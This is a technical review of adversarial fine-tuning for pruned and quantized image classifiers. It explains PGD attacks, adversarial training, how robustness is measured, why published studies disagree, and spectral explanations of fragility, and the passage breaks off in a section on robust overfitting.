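# Adversarial fine-tuning of compressed neural networks: how much robustness it restores and what it costs

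## Background: compression, adversarial examples and adversarial training

Engineers compress a trained neural network, most often by deleting some of its weights or storing them in fewer bits, so that it fits on a small device or costs less to run. The compressed network can classify ordinary images almost as well as before but still fail on images that someone has altered very slightly to fool it. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the compressed network for a few more epochs (passes through the training data) on images altered in this way.

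The dense model is the network before compression. It can be a standard model, trained only on ordinary images, or a robust model, trained on attacked ones. The choice considerably affects the results.

Most of the experiments use image classifiers, and many use the same few datasets and networks. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ships and frogs. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has digits at the same resolution, cropped from photographs of houses. ImageNet has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. ResNet-18 is an 18-layer convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights called filters across the image. It has about 11 million weights and shortcut connections that carry a signal past some of the layers. VGG16 is an older 16-layer convolutional network without shortcut connections, and its ImageNet version has 138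 million weights.

### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly changed to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained simply why slight changes are enough. Take one linear unit with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$. An attacker who moves every input by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels, three colors), so with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ and $m = 0.1$ the output moves by about 9.6, although no single pixel has visibly changed.

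Random noise of the same size does very little, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Networks trained with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without it (89.4%). Training on attacked digits reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make. In most of this literature, it caps the change to each pixel value separately. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight of the 255 brightness steps. The budget is a fairly crude proxy for a change too small to affect what a person sees. Robust accuracy can't be interpreted without the budget, because a large enough budget lets the attacker turn any image gray.

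Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, define the two accuracies that matter here. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model $f$ classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which the answer stays correct under every change within the budget:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\, i : f(x_i+\delta) = y_i \ \text{ for all } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

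Even if brightness can change only in whole steps, a CIFAR-10 image has up to $17^{3072}$ permitted versions at a budget of 8/255. Researchers can't test them all, so they run an attack that searches for one the network misclassifies.

### One step of projected gradient descent

The usual attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works out which direction of change in each pixel would raise the model's loss (its measure of error), takes a small step that way, pulls the image back inside the budget if it has strayed, and repeats. In symbols, with step size $\alpha$:

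$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label, and $\Pi$ the projection, which moves each pixel to the nearest permitted value. The attack increases the loss, so "descent" is accurate only if it refers to the negative loss.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the step 2/255, and follow three pixel values, in units of 1/255, partway through an attack that began at a random point inside the budget:

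| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 100 | 150 | 254 |
| Value before this step | 107 | 146 | 254 |
| Gradient of the loss | +0.3 | −0.02 | +1.1 |
| After a step of 2 | 109 | 144 | 256 |
| After projection | 108 | 144 | 255 |

Pixel A has reached the limit of its budget (100 + 8), and pixel C has reached the limit of the valid pixel range. Pixel B moves by a full 2 although its gradient is tiny, because the step uses only the gradient's sign. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses ten such steps (PGD-10) during training, with the same budget and step size.

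### Training on attacked inputs

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defense into one objective. On a training set of $N$ images it reads:

$$\min_{\theta} \ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the permitted change to each image that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the average loss low on those worst cases. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch with PGD, then updates the weights on the attacked images as in ordinary training. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the true inner maximum is the right one to follow. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked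 images still went down steadily.

PGD only approximates the inner maximum. The loss has many local peaks as a function of the perturbation, and PGD climbs from its starting point to one that may not be the highest. A perturbation that fools the model shows that the image is vulnerable, but if PGD finds none, a stronger attack might still succeed. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

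Mądry and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 network is a good illustration. At a budget of 8/255 it had these accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One gradient-sign step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

The network is the same in every row. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" gives evidence that PGD gets close to the best a gradient attack can do. PGD runs from 100,000 random starting points around a single image ended with tightly clustered losses, though the paper acknowledges that higher, isolated peaks might exist. Later work usually adds AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that tends to give lower robust accuracy than PGD alone.

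The results of adversarial training also depend on the quality of the attack used and the size of the network. Networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on one-step attacks at large budgets learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to PGD. Their smallest networks, when trained against PGD, predicted the same class for every image, though the same architecture learned the ordinary task without difficulty. These small networks were trained from scratch, so the result doesn't settle what happens when a large network is trained and then compressed, but it is a reason to expect that robustness needs more capacity than clean accuracy does.

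Adversarial training and adversarial fine-tuning share this objective but start from different weights. Thorsteinsson and colleagues reserve "adversarial training" for runs that begin from random weights and continue until convergence, and "adversarial fine-tuning" for training an already trained network for a few more epochs (three in their experiments). Others use "fine-tuning" more loosely. In *S2AP*, the fine-tuning stage lasts 100 epochs, as long as the original training. Standard fine-tuning also continues training from an already trained network, but on unmodified inputs.

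### Pruning

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero for good. The bookkeeping device is a mask $m$, a list of ones and zeros as long as the list of weights, and the pruned network computes with $\theta \odot m$, the two lists multiplied entry by entry. Sparsity is the share of weights that the mask removes. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Pruning*, a survey of 26 methods that aim to keep robustness while pruning, write the general task as a search for the best mask:

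$$\min_{m \in \{0,1\}^p,\ \|m\|_0 \le k} \ \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta \odot m,\, x_i,\, y_i), \qquad k = p\,(1 - \text{sparsity})$$

Here $p$ is the number of weights and $\|m\|_0$ is the number of ones in the mask. ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity keeps roughly 1.1 million of its 11 million weights. There are far too many ways to choose them for an exhaustive search, so every method takes some shortcut. The oldest and simplest is to remove the weights with the smallest absolute values.

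Unstructured pruning removes individual weights anywhere in the network, while structured pruning removes whole filters or neurons. Thorsteinsson and colleagues use a common structured method that sums the absolute values of the weights in each filter and removes the filters with the lowest sums. Removing a filter also removes the weights in the next layer that act on its output. Halving the filters in two consecutive layers therefore leaves the second layer with only a quarter of its weights, so pruning 50% of the filters does not give 50% weight sparsity.

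Unstructured pruning usually keeps more accuracy at a given sparsity because it can remove any individual weight. But the scattered zeros don't change the shape of the computation, so ordinary hardware gains little speed from them. According to *SPRUNN* (2026), a paper on structured pruning, the benefit is small except at high pruning rates. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) note in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, a survey of sparse computation on ordinary processors and graphics cards, that even then the benefit is hard to predict. Removing whole filters instead yields a smaller dense network that runs faster on the same machine. A robustness paper's report of 90% unstructured sparsity is therefore best read as a claim about size rather than speed.

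### Quantization

Quantization keeps all the weights and stores each one more coarsely. The most common scheme is uniform quantization, which Nagel, Amjad and colleagues (2021), in *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization*, define as follows:

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z;\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right), \qquad \hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$$

The bit width $b$ fixes how many levels there are. The scale $s$ is the gap between neighboring levels. The zero point $z$ is the integer that stands for exactly zero, and the clamp moves anything off the end of the grid to the last level. (Thorsteinsson and colleagues give $z$ the opposite sign, a difference of convention only.)

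Four bits give 16 levels. Covering the range from −0.6 to 0.9 requires $s = 1.5/15 = 0.1$ and $z = 6$. A weight of 0.43 becomes the integer 10 and converts back to 0.4, a rounding error of 0.03. A weight of 0.97 lies outside the range and converts back to 0.9, a clipping error. Widening the range avoids clipping but spaces the levels further apart, which increases the rounding error for the other numbers. With 8 bits the same range has 256 levels, and the largest rounding error inside it falls from 0.05 to about 0.003.

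The same formula applies to activations, the numbers that pass between layers. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for stored numbers by a factor of 4, and Nagel and colleagues estimate that it cuts the computation for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the values in a trained network. It requires no retraining or labels, and at most a small calibration set, typically 500 to 1,000 images, for choosing the ranges. Quantization-aware training (QAT) simulates the rounding during training so that the weights adapt to it. This requires labeled data and a training run. It also requires a workaround, the straight-through estimator, because the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere.

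At 8 bits, PTQ barely reduces clean accuracy. In Nagel and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, ResNet-18 went from 69.7% to 69.6%. At 4 bits, accuracy depends heavily on how the weights are rounded. Rounding every weight to its nearest level gave the same network 24.0%, while choosing the rounding direction to preserve each layer's output gave 68.6%. QAT reached between 68% and 69% with the activations also at 4 bits. All of these figures are for unmodified images.

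Two other kinds of compression appear occasionally. Low-rank factorization replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two thin ones. For example, replacing a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with a 1,000 by 50 matrix and a 50 by 1,000 matrix reduces the number of entries from a million to 100,000. Distillation trains a small "student" network to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher".

### Train, compress, fine-tune

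Most work on compression follows a three-step recipe that Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) set out for pruning in *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*. They trained a network, removed every weight below a threshold, and retrained the rest while keeping the removed weights at zero. This reduced VGG16 from 138 million weights to 10.3 million with no loss of accuracy on ImageNet. On AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet network, accuracy without retraining began to fall when about a third of the connections were left, but with repeated rounds of pruning and retraining it held until about a tenth were left. Retraining worked better when it continued from the surviving weights than when it reinitialized them, which is why the third step counts as fine-tuning. Retraining AlexNet took 173 hours, compared with 75 hours for the original training.

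Attacked inputs can enter at any of the steps.

| Step | On ordinary inputs | On attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Standard training gives a standard dense model | Adversarial training gives a robust dense model |
| Compress | Prune the smallest weights, or round the numbers as they stand | Choose the mask that keeps the loss on attacked inputs low, or run QAT on attacked inputs |
| Fine-tune | Standard fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |

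QAT doesn't fit neatly into the table's categories because it compresses and trains at the same time. With PTQ, the last step is optional if only clean accuracy matters, because 8-bit rounding barely reduces it.

The choices in the three rows are largely independent, so two papers that both report on "a pruned robust network" may have done quite different things. *S2AP* uses attacked inputs at all three steps. Thorsteinsson and colleagues' larger experiments start from a standard model, compress it without regard to attacks, and use attacked inputs only in the final few epochs, which requires by far the least computation if it works. Of the 26 methods in the *Adversarial Pruning* survey, 15 prune after training, and nearly all of those use adversarial training both before and after pruning. The other 11 prune before or during training, so they don't follow the same order of steps.

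## Measuring how much robustness compression removed, and why

A model trained only on ordinary images has almost no robustness to lose. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer (an image classifier built from attention layers instead of convolutions) on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. They attacked it with AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The model classified 11.1% of attacked images correctly at a budget of 2/255, 0.2% at 4/255 and none at 8/255, where compression could not have lowered accuracy any further.

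An adversarially trained model can lose its robustness when it is compressed. In *Towards Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2019) adversarially trained a VGG16 that reached 43.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 at 8/255. Pruning most of its filters and fine-tuning it on ordinary images reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

Adversarial fine-tuning can restore robustness that a robust model lost in compression. Any robustness that a compressed standard model gains from fine-tuning is new, as in the larger experiments of Thorsteinsson and colleagues. People use "lost robustness" for both cases, which makes it unclear whether fine-tuning restored robustness or added it.

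### What to measure, and when

Three networks need testing: the dense one, the compressed one before any further training, and the compressed one after fine-tuning. Each needs both a clean and a robust accuracy, with the same attack, budget and test images throughout. The drop in robust accuracy from the first network to the second is what compression removed, and the rise from the second to the third is what fine-tuning restored. The VGG16 of Sehwag and colleagues shows why the middle measurement is worth the trouble:

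| VGG16 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10, 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, adversarially trained | 81.6% | 43.3% |
| 50% of weights pruned, no fine-tuning | 78.1% | 40.0% |
| 50% of weights pruned, standard fine-tuning | 84.9% | 31.8% |
| 90% of weights pruned, no fine-tuning | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 90% of weights pruned, standard fine-tuning | 86.1% | 22.9% |
| 90% of filters pruned, no fine-tuning | 10.0% | 10.0% |
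| 90% of filters pruned, standard fine-tuning | 86.4% | 0.0% |

At 50% sparsity, pruning alone lowered robust accuracy by 3.3 points, and standard fine-tuning, the usual repair, lowered it by another 8.2. Someone who tested only the dense network and the finished one would attribute all 11.5 points to pruning. Clean accuracy would not reveal the loss, because it was higher in every fine-tuned network than in the dense one.

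The 10.0% entries need care because, with ten classes, a network that gives every image the same label scores 10% both on clean images and under any attack. Attacks can't change its output, but the network is useless. A robust accuracy near 10% therefore means little without the clean accuracy. A working network can score well below 10% under attack, because the attack pushes it toward wrong answers.

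There is also a confound in this experiment. Sehwag and colleagues pruned in up to 40 small steps with five epochs of fine-tuning after each, so the most heavily pruned networks also had the most standard fine-tuning. The natural control is to fine-tune the dense network for equally long without pruning it. They ran this control on a different network, one trained so that a verification program could prove many of its answers safe from any permitted change. Five epochs of standard training, with no pruning at all, cut the share of test images with such a proof from 51% to 6.5%. Ordinary training can evidently erase robustness quickly by itself. (They also compared the gradients of the two training objectives and found opposite signs for 52% of the weights, which they read as a conflict. Two unrelated gradients would disagree on about half of the weights anyway, so the five-epoch result is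 much better evidence.)

The attack budget has to leave room for robust accuracy to rise or fall. Barsbey and colleagues tested standard models at a quarter of the usual 8/255, because at the full budget every version scored about zero, which hid the differences between them. They also report robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which helps distinguish a network that has become specifically vulnerable to attack from one that has become worse at everything.

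### Why the published results disagree

Sehwag and colleagues concluded that ordinary pruning pipelines fail to keep a network robust. Consistent with this, *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* (2019), which combines pruning with adversarial training, argues that robustness needs a significantly larger network than clean accuracy does, so compression has to account for robustness from the start.

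Other researchers found that compression did not harm robustness, or even improved it. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reported that moderately pruned networks resist attacks better than dense ones. *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (Jordao and Pedrini, 2021) proposed pruning as a defense. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models* (Vora, Patwari and colleagues, 2023) found that removing up to half of the filters left robustness about the same.

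The experiments behind these conclusions have little in common. In every row below, the network had further training on ordinary images during or after pruning:

| Study | Starting model | Attack and budget | Removed | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sehwag and colleagues | Robust VGG16 | PGD-10, 8/255 | 90% of weights | 43.3% to 22.9% |
| Guo and colleagues | Standard two-layer network, MNIST | One gradient-sign step, 0.1 | 98% of weights | 26.6% to 38.2% |
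| Jordao and Pedrini | Standard ResNet56 | One gradient-sign step, 8/255 | Filters | Up 3.7 points |
| Jordao and Pedrini | Standard VGG16 | One gradient-sign step, 8/255 | Filters | Down 2.2 points |
| Vora and colleagues | Standard ResNet50 | PGD against the dense network, 0.3 | 50% of filters | 7.8% to 8.3% |

**Weak attacks** account for a good part of the disagreement. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023) reviewed this literature in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* and noted that the two studies reporting a benefit from pruning alone, by Guo and colleagues and by Jordao and Pedrini, gave no results for PGD. A single gradient-sign step uses only the slope of the loss at the original image. If pruning changes the shape of the loss nearby, the step can fail to find an image that fools the network, and accuracy under attack rises even though such images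 still exist within the budget.

Guo and colleagues also used DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network by a linear one and looks for the shortest change to the input that flips the answer. For the MNIST network in the table, the average length of that change fell from 1.39 to 1.11 after pruning. Pruning therefore made the network look 12 points more robust under the one-step attack but about 20% less robust under DeepFool. The one-step attack measures a change by the largest change to any pixel, and DeepFool measures it by the straight-line length of the whole change, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but I wouldn't call such a network more robust.

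Jordao and Pedrini's evidence is weaker than their summary suggests. Their "average improvement" combines results from three attacks with clean accuracy. For VGG16, the average is +0.63 points, but the gain comes from clean images (+0.89) and images with a blacked-out central square (+4.86). Pruning made VGG16 less robust to the gradient attack.

O'Brien Weiss, Alves and Kundu (2022) ran a test close to the missing one in *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning*. They pruned four standard CIFAR-10 networks by factors of 2 to 32, fine-tuned them on ordinary images, and attacked each pruned network directly with PGD-10 at 8/255. No pruning method gave enough robust accuracy to serve as a defense. ResNet20 became slightly more robust as compression increased, while the robustness of the other three networks fluctuated without a pattern.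 This is good evidence that the benefit seen under one-step attacks provides little real protection.

Vora and colleagues used PGD, but their setup could hardly have detected harm from pruning. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their budget of 0.3 is almost ten times the usual 8/255, and their four dense networks already scored below chance, between 7.1% and 7.8%. They also generated the attacked images using the dense network and tested the pruned networks on the same images. This measures whether an attack transfers, which is a realistic concern when the dense model is public, but an attacker who targets the pruned network directly will usually do better. Accuracy had more room to fall under their weaker attacks. Under one of these, ResNet50 dropped from 68.3% to 60.4% after losing half its filters, but its clean accuracy dropped by nearly the same amount, from 78.1% to 70.4%.

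Guo and colleagues found that robustness rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell, sometimes before clean accuracy began to fall. With 99% of its weights removed, a small convolutional network for MNIST became less robust. Its accuracy under a one-step attack fell from 78.9% to 67.9%, and the average change DeepFool needed to fool it shrank from 2.72 to 1.74. Pavlitska and colleagues fairly consistently found in their review that robustness fell before accuracy. The gap was modest in Sehwag and colleagues' VGG16 without fine-tuning, where robust accuracy had lost 5% of its original value with 49% of the weights removed, and clean accuracy had lost the same proportion at 59%.

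The starting model also matters. The studies that found no harm all began with standard models, which had little robustness to lose at realistic perturbation budgets, while Sehwag and colleagues began with robust ones. Even a robust model can tolerate moderate pruning if training remains adversarial. Pavlitska and colleagues describe an unpublished 2018 study by Wang and colleagues in which a robust network with fewer than half of its weights removed was slightly more accurate and more robust than the dense original.

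The evidence on quantization is similarly split, but there is less of it. Pavlitska and colleagues found one study in which plain quantization hurt robustness and one in which it helped, and only the first used PGD. According to O'Brien Weiss and colleagues, the rounding in quantization can also affect attacks directly, muting small perturbations and amplifying large ones.

### Why compressible layers are easier to attack

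Barsbey and colleagues offer an explanation for why structured compression harms robustness. A layer is easy to compress when a few of its filters, or a few directions in its input, account for most of its output. An attacker can then concentrate the whole perturbation in those directions, which the layer amplifies.

The spectral version of the argument uses a matrix's singular values. A weight matrix $W$ stretches its input by different factors along different perpendicular directions, and the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ are those factors. The largest, written $\|W\|_2$, is the most that the layer can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm $\|W\|_F$ measures the overall size of the weights: it is the square root of the sum of their squares, and also of the sum of the squared singular values. The bound connects the two:

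$$\|W\|_2 \ \le\ \frac{1-r}{1-\beta}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h}}{k}\cdot\|W\|_F$$

- $h$ is the width of the layer, and so the number of singular values.
- $k$ is how many of them count as dominant.
- $r$ is the share of their total that lies outside the top $k$. Barsbey and colleagues write it as $\epsilon_\sigma$; it has nothing to do with the perturbation budget.
- $\beta$ is the spread within the top $k$: the smallest of them equals $(1-\beta)$ times the largest.

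The top $k$ singular values add up to $(1-r)$ times the total of all singular values, and this total is at most $\sqrt{h}\,\|W\|_F$ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Each of the top $k$ is at least $(1-\beta)\sigma_1$, so their sum is at least $k(1-\beta)\sigma_1$. Combining these inequalities and dividing by $k(1-\beta)$ gives the bound on $\sigma_1$.

A compressible layer has a small $r$ at a small $k$, and both push the bound up. A higher ceiling doesn't prove that the layer actually stretches more, though, so the paper's appendix adds a floor:

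$$\sqrt{\frac{1-h r^2}{k}}\ \|W\|_F \ \le\ \|W\|_2$$

Take two layers of width 2, one with singular values (1, 1) and the other with (1.4, 0.2). Both have the same Frobenius norm, since 1 + 1 = 2 and 1.96 + 0.04 = 2. With $k = 1$, the formulas give:

| Singular values | Share lost by keeping only the largest ($r$) | Floor | Actual largest stretch | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
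| 1.4, 0.2 | 12.5% | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.75 |

The second layer is much easier to compress, and it multiplies the length of a perturbation along its strongest direction by 1.4, while the first layer leaves the length unchanged. Ten layers like the second, with their strongest directions aligned, would multiply the length by about 29. Real layers are seldom this well aligned, so Barsbey and colleagues include a correction for how closely the strongest directions of neighboring layers match.

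Dropping the 0.2 leaves the 1.4 unchanged. The theory therefore explains why networks that compress well tend to be fragile, and why their compressed versions remain fragile. It doesn't imply that compressing a given network must make it more fragile. Accordingly, most of the paper's experiments compare uncompressed networks that differ in how compressible they are.

A similar bound for filters and neurons depends on the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. That sum is how far an attacker can move one neuron by shifting every input by one unit, as with the linear unit in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. The largest sum grows if a few rows hold most of the weight, but the bound falls when the weights within each row are sparse. Consistent with this, in an experiment, a penalty on individual weights partly offset the damage from concentrated rows, but it did not help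 against concentrated singular values. Sparsity within rows may be why Guo and colleagues, who removed single weights, saw benefits from moderate pruning. Their theory also predicts that randomly removing single weights makes a network less sensitive.

Multiplying the layer bounds together, with the correction for alignment, gives a limit $\hat{L}$ on how much the network can amplify a change before its last layer. For two classes and a last layer with weights $C$:

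$$\text{loss under attack} \ \le\ \text{clean loss} + \varepsilon\,\hat{L}\,\|C\|_2$$

Here the budget $\varepsilon$ caps the straight-line length of the whole change to the input. To test the bound, Barsbey and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and varied how compressible the layers were. The bound had a correlation of 0.947 with the measured gap between attacked and clean loss, but was about ten times too large. It therefore ranks these small networks well but is unsuitable for predicting how much robustness a particular network will lose.

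The effect also appears in much larger networks. Researchers fine-tuned a pretrained Swin Transformer, another attention-based classifier, on SVHN with an increasingly strong penalty that concentrates weight in fewer neurons. Clean accuracy fell only from 88.9% to 87.5%, while robust accuracy under AutoPGD at 2/255 fell from 38.4% to 8.3%. They observed the mechanism in a smaller network. Attacks on an ordinary network spread over all of the 20 strongest directions they plotted, while attacks on a compressible one concentrated on a few. PGD found such a direction within six steps, while an attack with access only to the network's outputs took about 200.

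Concentration also makes the network more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which are single fixed changes that fool it on many different images. Scaling up all the weights made ordinary attacks more effective, but not universal ones. A mild sparsity penalty sometimes raised robustness a little at first, probably because it also shrinks the weights overall. That fits the rise and fall in robustness that Guo and colleagues saw.

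Adversarial training of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with attacked images in half of each batch and a perturbation budget of 8/255, raised robust accuracy at every level of compressibility, but accuracy under attack still declined as the network became more compressible. The less compressible network was more robust before pruning, but the more compressible one held up considerably better as more filters were removed. Two changes based on the theory improved the results. One varied the amount of pruning by layer so that each layer lost the same share of its filter strength, and the other penalized differences among the largest filters during training. Some existing adversarial pruning methods also keep the layers' maximum stretch low, although they weren't designed to.

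In an experiment reported in the appendix, Barsbey and colleagues took an adversarially trained ResNet18, pruned its filters layer by layer and fine-tuned it until it stopped improving. As pruning increased, robustness fell much faster than clean accuracy, whether the fine-tuning was standard or adversarial.

Sehwag and colleagues found the reverse in their adversarially fine-tuned VGG16, which lost 1.7 points of robust accuracy and 12.6 points of clean accuracy when 90% of its filters were removed. Several differences could explain this. They trained only on attacked images, while Barsbey and colleagues mixed in ordinary ones, and they pruned gradually, with fine-tuning at every step. They also tested with plain PGD, which is weaker than AutoPGD. No experiment has separated these explanations, so it is not yet clear whether adversarial fine-tuning protects robustness better than clean accuracy.

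### Robust boundaries need more capacity

An older explanation is the network's size. Mądry and colleagues argued that a robust classifier needs a more complicated boundary, because it must keep the whole box of permitted changes around each image on the correct side, not just the image itself.

For example, if two images of one class are at (0, 0) and (10, 0) and an image of another class is at (5, 1), a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the classes. If an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 0.6, each image could end up anywhere in a box around its original position. The boxes around the first two images reach up to 0.6 and the box around the third reaches down to 0.4, so no straight line can separate the classes. A bent boundary still can, because the boxes don't touch. A network that can draw only straight lines therefore has enough capacity for clean accuracy here but too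 little for robust accuracy.

This would explain why robustness tends to fail first as a network shrinks, but capacity can't be the only factor, since making a network smaller can also help up to a point. *Sparsity Winning Twice* (2022) reports that adversarially trained dense networks do much worse on attacked test images than on attacked training images, and that a suitable amount of sparsity narrows this gap.

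How a network is made small also affects its robustness. Sehwag and colleagues pruned and adversarially fine-tuned one VGG16, and adversarially trained another from scratch at a tenth of the width. The pruned network reached 69.0% clean and 41.6% robust accuracy, against 59.2% and 37.8% for the narrow one. The pruned network had more training in total, which may account for some of the difference. But *Adversarial Robustness vs Model Compression, or Both?* also found that small networks trained from scratch could not be both accurate and robust, even when they started from the large network's initial weights. Some of the extra capacity seems to be necessary for finding a robust solution, but can be removed afterward.

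## Running adversarial fine-tuning after compression

Adversarial fine-tuning of a pruned network follows the same loop as adversarial training, except that the weights that pruning removed have to stay at zero. The procedure has four steps:

1. Prune the network and fix the mask $m$. Set aside about 1,000 training images for step 4.
2. For each batch, run PGD against the pruned network, $f(\theta \odot m)$, to find a perturbation for every image.
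3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images and update only the surviving weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
4. After every epoch, attack the held-out images and record the robust accuracy. At the end, keep the weights from the epoch that scored highest.

A quantized network has no mask. The same loop applies, but rounding blocks the gradient that both the attack and the update need.

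Much of the evidence on individual settings comes from *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which varied one setting at a time while training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. With the default settings, the network reached 82.5% clean accuracy, 53.6% under PGD-10 and 48.5% under AutoAttack. These experiments trained uncompressed networks from scratch for 110 epochs, so the results are only a rough guide to a short fine-tuning run on a pruned network.

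### The mask and the attack

Fixing the pruning mask first separates choosing which weights to keep from training them. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues searched for a mask for 20 epochs with the weights frozen, then froze the mask and fine-tuned the weights.

If the network multiplies its weights by the pruning mask whenever it computes an output, the removed weights get a gradient of zero. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, also leaves zero weights at zero. Momentum left over from earlier training can still move the removed weights, so reapplying the mask after each update is safest.

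The attack has to target the pruned network in its current state, because images that fooled it in the first epoch may not fool it in the third. Early experiments did not do this. *DeepFool* (2015), which introduced the attack of that name, fine-tuned small trained networks for five epochs at half the learning rate, using the same attacked images throughout. Fine-tuning on DeepFool's images could improve test accuracy, while fine-tuning on images from one gradient-sign step lowered it in every experiment. Magnifying the perturbations too far made the networks less robust.

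Most researchers now use 10 or 20 PGD steps per batch. Fewer steps take less compute, but they can reduce robustness in a way that testing only with PGD may miss. When Pang and colleagues cut the attack short during training, clean accuracy rose from 82.5% to about 86% and accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than a point, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.5% to between 46.0% and 46.6%.

Unlike ordinary training, adversarial fine-tuning requires choosing whether batch normalization layers run in training or evaluation mode during the PGD attack. These layers rescale activations using a mean and a variance, which come from the current batch in training mode and from stored running averages in evaluation mode. Pang and colleagues found that, across six architectures, attacking in evaluation mode raised clean accuracy by 0.9 to 1.9 points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.3.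 Evaluation mode also matches how the network will run when deployed. Right after pruning, though, the stored averages still come from the dense network, so it makes sense to pass some batches through the pruned network in training mode before the first attack.

### The loss

The simplest choice is the one Mądry and colleagues used, cross-entropy (the usual classification loss) on the attacked images. The main alternative is TRADES, which keeps the ordinary loss on the clean image and adds a penalty when the attack changes the network's prediction:

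$$L(f(x), y) \ + \ \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ. $\beta$ sets the weight of robustness relative to clean accuracy. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues used TRADES for pretraining, pruning and fine-tuning.

The choice between plain adversarial training and TRADES seems to matter less than people once thought. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) compared the two losses on the same wide residual network (a ResNet with many more filters per layer) under the same 20-step PGD attack. Plain adversarial training reached 57.7% robust accuracy when they kept its best checkpoint, while the best published figure for TRADES was 56.6%.

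Including attacks in the fine-tuning loss at all matters more. Sehwag and colleagues recommend using the same training objective before and after pruning. When they did this, their four CIFAR-10 networks kept an average of 92.5% of their robust accuracy and 93% of their clean accuracy at a tenth of the original size.

Adversarial fine-tuning can perturb the weights as well as the images. In *S2AP*, Piras and colleagues slightly shift the weights left after pruning in the direction that raises the loss most, compute the gradient there, and use it to update the weights. This is meant to find weights that keep the network robust even if they change slightly. Together with a similar change to the mask search, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to about two percentage points.

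### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

Rice and colleagues showed that after a certain point in adversarial training, a network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting attacks on new ones. They named this robust overfitting. In ordinary training, by contrast, it is usually safe to train for as long as possible, because test accuracy keeps improving or levels off.

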